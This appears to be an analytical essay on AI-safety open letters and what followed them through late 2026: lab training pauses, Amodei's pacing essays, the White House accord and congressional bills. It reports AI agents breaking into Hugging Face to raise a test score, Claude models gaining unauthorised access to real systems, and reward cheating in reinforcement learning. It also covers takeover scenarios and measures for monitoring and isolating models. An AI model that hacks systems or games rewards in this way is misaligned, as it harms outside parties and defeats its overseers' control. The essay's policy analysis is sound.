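FLI's demands became steadily stronger. It asked for research in 2015, a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. In 2024, frontier-lab staff asked for protection when they warned people, then supported a bill. In 2026 they asked only for tools that might make it possible to slow down, which was less than the pause FLI had asked for in 2023.

In its statement, CAIS named the risk of extinction, which FLI's drafters had avoided mentioning in 2015, but asked for almost nothing. The statement probably made it easier for later organisers to talk about extinction without seeming eccentric.

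The organisers also changed whom they asked to act. With funding, researchers could do what the 2015 signatories wanted on their own, but only the labs could carry out a pause. None of the leading labs paused, and most later organisers turned to governments, which can bind every company in a country at once.

Academics were prominent in 2015, while *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by employees of AI companies, who had less excuse for waiting. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This is a fair challenge to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, but not to most of the signatories. Even a chief scientist may not speak for the company. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that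 rival labs' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Amodei supports slowing down now, though he didn't in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have given researchers little to study, because the models could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are much more useful for this research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

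This argument reasonably explains why alignment researchers would gain more from a pause in 2026. It is weaker as an objection to the 2023 letter, because FLI also wanted the pause to allow time for audits, regulators and liability rules. Governments could have started on those without a more capable model to study.

### What organisers give up for a longer list

The pause letter, *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier* show the choice organisers face between making a precise demand and attracting many signatures.

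FLI's pause letter demanded a six-month pause, which was specific enough that anyone could see by the end of September 2023 that the leading labs had not complied. The letter has tens of thousands of signatures because FLI let the public sign. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have ordered a pause, did not sign, and some signatories disagreed with the main demand.

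*A Right to Warn* was also precise, but its 13 signatories all came from the labs. It asked companies for specific commitments, so readers could compare each one with what OpenAI later did. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted about a hundred times as many signatories from the same kind of background. Its wording only partly explains the difference. The staff who signed in 2026 had also just seen a serious accident, and two of their employers supported the appeal.

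The longer list had a drawback, because the US government could fund one research project on verification and claim to have done what the staff asked. Others could also overstate what the letter supported. CNN reported that the signatories were urging the government to regulate the technology and slow its pace, when they had asked only for the means to do so. According to The Next Web, Representative Ted Lieu tied the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill, which the letter does not mention.

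Organisers could avoid some of this by letting each signatory tick the measures they support, such as chip tracking, outside audits or an immediate pause. The list of signatories would stay long, and readers could see how many people supported each measure. *Pacing the Frontier* had only optional comments, and 94% of the 1,171 signatories in a later copy, credited to akrolsmir, left none.

### Attention and promises in 2023

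A statement can attract public attention, obtain promises, change what companies do, or lead to a law. Attention is the easiest to get, and supporters can easily mistake it for the others. To decide whether a statement caused a later event, it helps to know what came first, what else could explain the event, and whether the decision-makers mentioned the statement. A mention is useful evidence but can mislead, since politicians often quote a text to support something they had already decided.

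#### The pause that did not happen

The pause letter succeeded in attracting attention. More than three years later, the Associated Press still linked to it as background when it reported Anthropic's latest delay. But the letter did not change what the labs did. Sam Altman told an event at MIT in April 2023 that OpenAI was doing other work on GPT-4, although it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed.

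In May, two months after FLI's letter, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published their own ideas for governing superintelligence. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year. According to The Decoder, they did not want similar rules for weaker technology because these would distract attention from the systems that worried them. FLI had wanted to stop anything stronger than GPT-4, while OpenAI's leaders were discussing limits only for systems that did not yet exist.

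#### The Bletchley summit

There is better evidence that the extinction statement influenced the British government. CAIS published it on 30 May 2023. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park.

Sunak had other reasons. His government had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. He had also met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before CAIS announced that they had signed. Those conversations could have persuaded him without any public statement. ChatGPT's success had put AI on governments' agendas, and Britain wanted a prominent role in it.

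So Sunak was probably already moving towards a summit. The statement gave him a short quotation from hundreds of experts that he could use to justify talking about extinction. This is the clearest case of a head of government citing one of the statements to explain a policy.

The summit produced mostly promises and gave no one the legal power to stop a dangerous model. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "catastrophic" harm. Several labs agreed to let governments test new models. Britain also set up the body now called the AI Security Institute, a lasting addition to the government's work.

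### The Hugging Face breach

Before July 2026, people who warned about loss of control mostly made arguments about future systems. Then OpenAI's agents, which were current AI systems, broke into Hugging Face to score higher on a test, without anyone asking them to attack the company.

The damage was small. Amodei was more worried about what a similar but more capable group of agents could do. He wrote that within six to twelve months, such a group might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also noted that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

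#### Did the staff letter cause the pauses?

*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and at the end of the month Anthropic said it had paused some of its own for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw both pauses as a direct result of the letter. The OpenAI employee known as roon called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter.

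The order of events is weak evidence for that, because the breach came before both the letter and the companies' announcements and could have led to each separately. The work the labs stopped is more informative. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which both companies had identified as a source of their problems because a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating.

OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems, control their network connections and expand its monitoring, which would help prevent another escape. The staff had instead asked for government support for pacing automated AI research across the industry.

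OpenAI's second reason was early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI had written that framework long before the staff letter. The company said Astra was not involved in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so this concern might have slowed the model anyway. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

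Anthropic had incidents of its own that could explain its pause. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth found by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Gizmodo, the company had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, more than three months before the staff letter.

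Anthropic mentioned the letter in the same post. It said many employees had signed, and it promised to explain in the coming weeks how the company would contribute to coordinated pacing. But it did not give the letter as its reason for pausing. The breach and the labs' other security problems explain the pauses much better. The letter may have affected how the companies described the pauses, and perhaps made it easier for managers to admit publicly that they had slowed down.

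#### How much the labs slowed

In mid-August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". These changes in conduct went further than anything the labs did in 2023.

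The pauses did not stop new products. Mowshowitz noted that in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI and Google each released two new models. The companies may have trained these models before the pauses, so the labs may still have slowed down, but customers saw little sign of it.

People who wanted more caution disagreed about how much the pauses mattered. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing need not mean a fixed delay, but that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2025 brief on its restructuring, called the pauses a good first step, but told Nolan he wanted pacing to be "predictable" and "verifiable" rather than dependent on each company's decisions after an accident.

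### Amodei's essay and the other executives

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared shortly after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but the company had already promised on 31 August to say more about pacing within weeks. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing or tone of Amodei's statement, but Anthropic would have announced something without it.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the breach had shown how agents could misbehave together. He links to the staff letter when he uses its phrase "pacing the frontier", but does not list it as a reason. He had signed the letter himself, so it is unlikely to have changed his mind, but it may have helped him by showing that many employees at rival labs would support a slowdown.

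Altman was moving in the same direction, saying on a podcast in July that AI development might have to slow to give society time to prepare, according to CNN. The Irish Times reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's essay. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) also lists Zuckerberg among the executives who called for a slowdown. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's remarks in July, when he complained about doom and called tight control of AI "abandoning our values".

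Agreeing with an essay is at most a promise, and the easiest part to check is the commitment by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. By late November, evaluators had begun work, according to Amodei. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found that the labs were not giving them everything employees see, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property. Even so, outsiders now work inside the labs, which they did not do before September. None of the statements in the table asked for exactly this arrangement, though it could become one of the tools that the July signatories wanted.

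### What Washington accepted

The White House chose voluntary oversight before the staff wrote their letter. A June executive order set up a framework for the government to review some models before release, with many of its standards kept secret. In August, officials discussed the framework with several leading AI companies, according to CNN.

On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei writes that the accord supports industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators, published 17 days earlier. The timing makes some influence plausible, but he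 is describing the success of his own idea, and Trump's officials had been working on voluntary checks since June.

Trump accepted outside checks but refused to slow development. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day of the accord. When the staff published their letter, the economist Christian Catalini raised the usual objection: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Amodei answers that the US can keep its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and so can take some extra time. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does. Trump has not accepted Amodei's argument.

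The staff's request was specifically about international work. The closest step so far is a hotline through which the US and China can report AI incidents to each other, for which Amodei praised the White House. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it cannot measure or limit how fast a lab trains models. It is also a natural response to the Hugging Face breach, so it would be hard to attribute to the letter.

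#### Congress

Some members of Congress want much more. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would:

- prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence;
- pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety rules;
- create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

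The first of these is close to FLI's October 2025 demand, and the pause is similar to the one FLI called for in its 2023 letter. The bill came eleven months after FLI's statement, but also two months after the breach, so the similarity alone does not show where the sponsors got the idea.

Legislators do cite lab staff. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn the public before Congress acted, then called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Few staff had asked for a ban, and *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for one. She used their worry as evidence for her own policy conclusion, which gives the signatories influence but little control over the result.

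No federal law has resulted. Sanders wants the new Democratic majority to act after the November elections, but the president, who has promised not to slow AI development, could still veto a bill to pause it. The existing laws came from the states, and California's SB 53 does not limit how fast a lab can develop AI.

### The proposals of 30 November

On November 30, Anthropic's Amodei published a second essay with an outline for federal law, and OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and Brockman for shared limits on superintelligence.

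#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Shaya Zarkesh's open letter to his former colleagues at Anthropic is dated 1 December, so it probably came too late to have any effect.

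Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build others, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than the last, except for safety work, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. If a lab finished four such models in a year, Anthropic's rule would keep them out of its research for 56 days in total, and a 60-day rule would keep them out for 240. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

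Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that China is a reason not to pause alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Until he does, it is hard to know whether a treaty would change his mind or he simply wants to keep building.

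#### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that it could reliably monitor its model.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* pieces, perplexity is (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*), where *p₁* is the probability the model gave to the correct first piece, *p₂* to the correct second piece, and so on. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one half, its perplexity falls to 2.

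Perplexity gives developers one number to compare, but only if they use the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Perplexity could also miss the danger that led to the pauses, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. That is a good reason to use other tests as well, as OpenAI proposes.

The proposal overlaps with FLI's call for a prohibition, since Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But FLI wants nobody to build it until scientists and the public agree, whereas OpenAI would let developers continue past each threshold once they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. The details of who would judge this are not yet settled.

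#### Why both companies moved

There are several possible causes. In early November METR published a report on how quickly AI was speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, the report led many people to expect superintelligence sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The MisAnthropic statement and Anthropic's share sale also came that month.

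Sceptics can point to that share sale, since a reputation for caution may help to attract buyers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. But attracting buyers cannot be the whole explanation for the delay, because Anthropic announced it after raising the money, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up.

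The clearest link between OpenAI's proposal and an earlier statement is Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and later helped design what he had asked for. The proposal builds on an essay he wrote on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In the essay, he asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress, the sort of tool the signatories had wanted. Another signatory, John Schulman, had written beside his signature that he hoped labs would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Pachocki might have written the same essay without signing the statement, and OpenAI's leaders had discussed limits on progress since 2023.

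OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has therefore decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, even though competitors could learn from this. If someone outside OpenAI can check them, figures like these could help Anthropic judge whether OpenAI is slowing down and decide whether to do the same.
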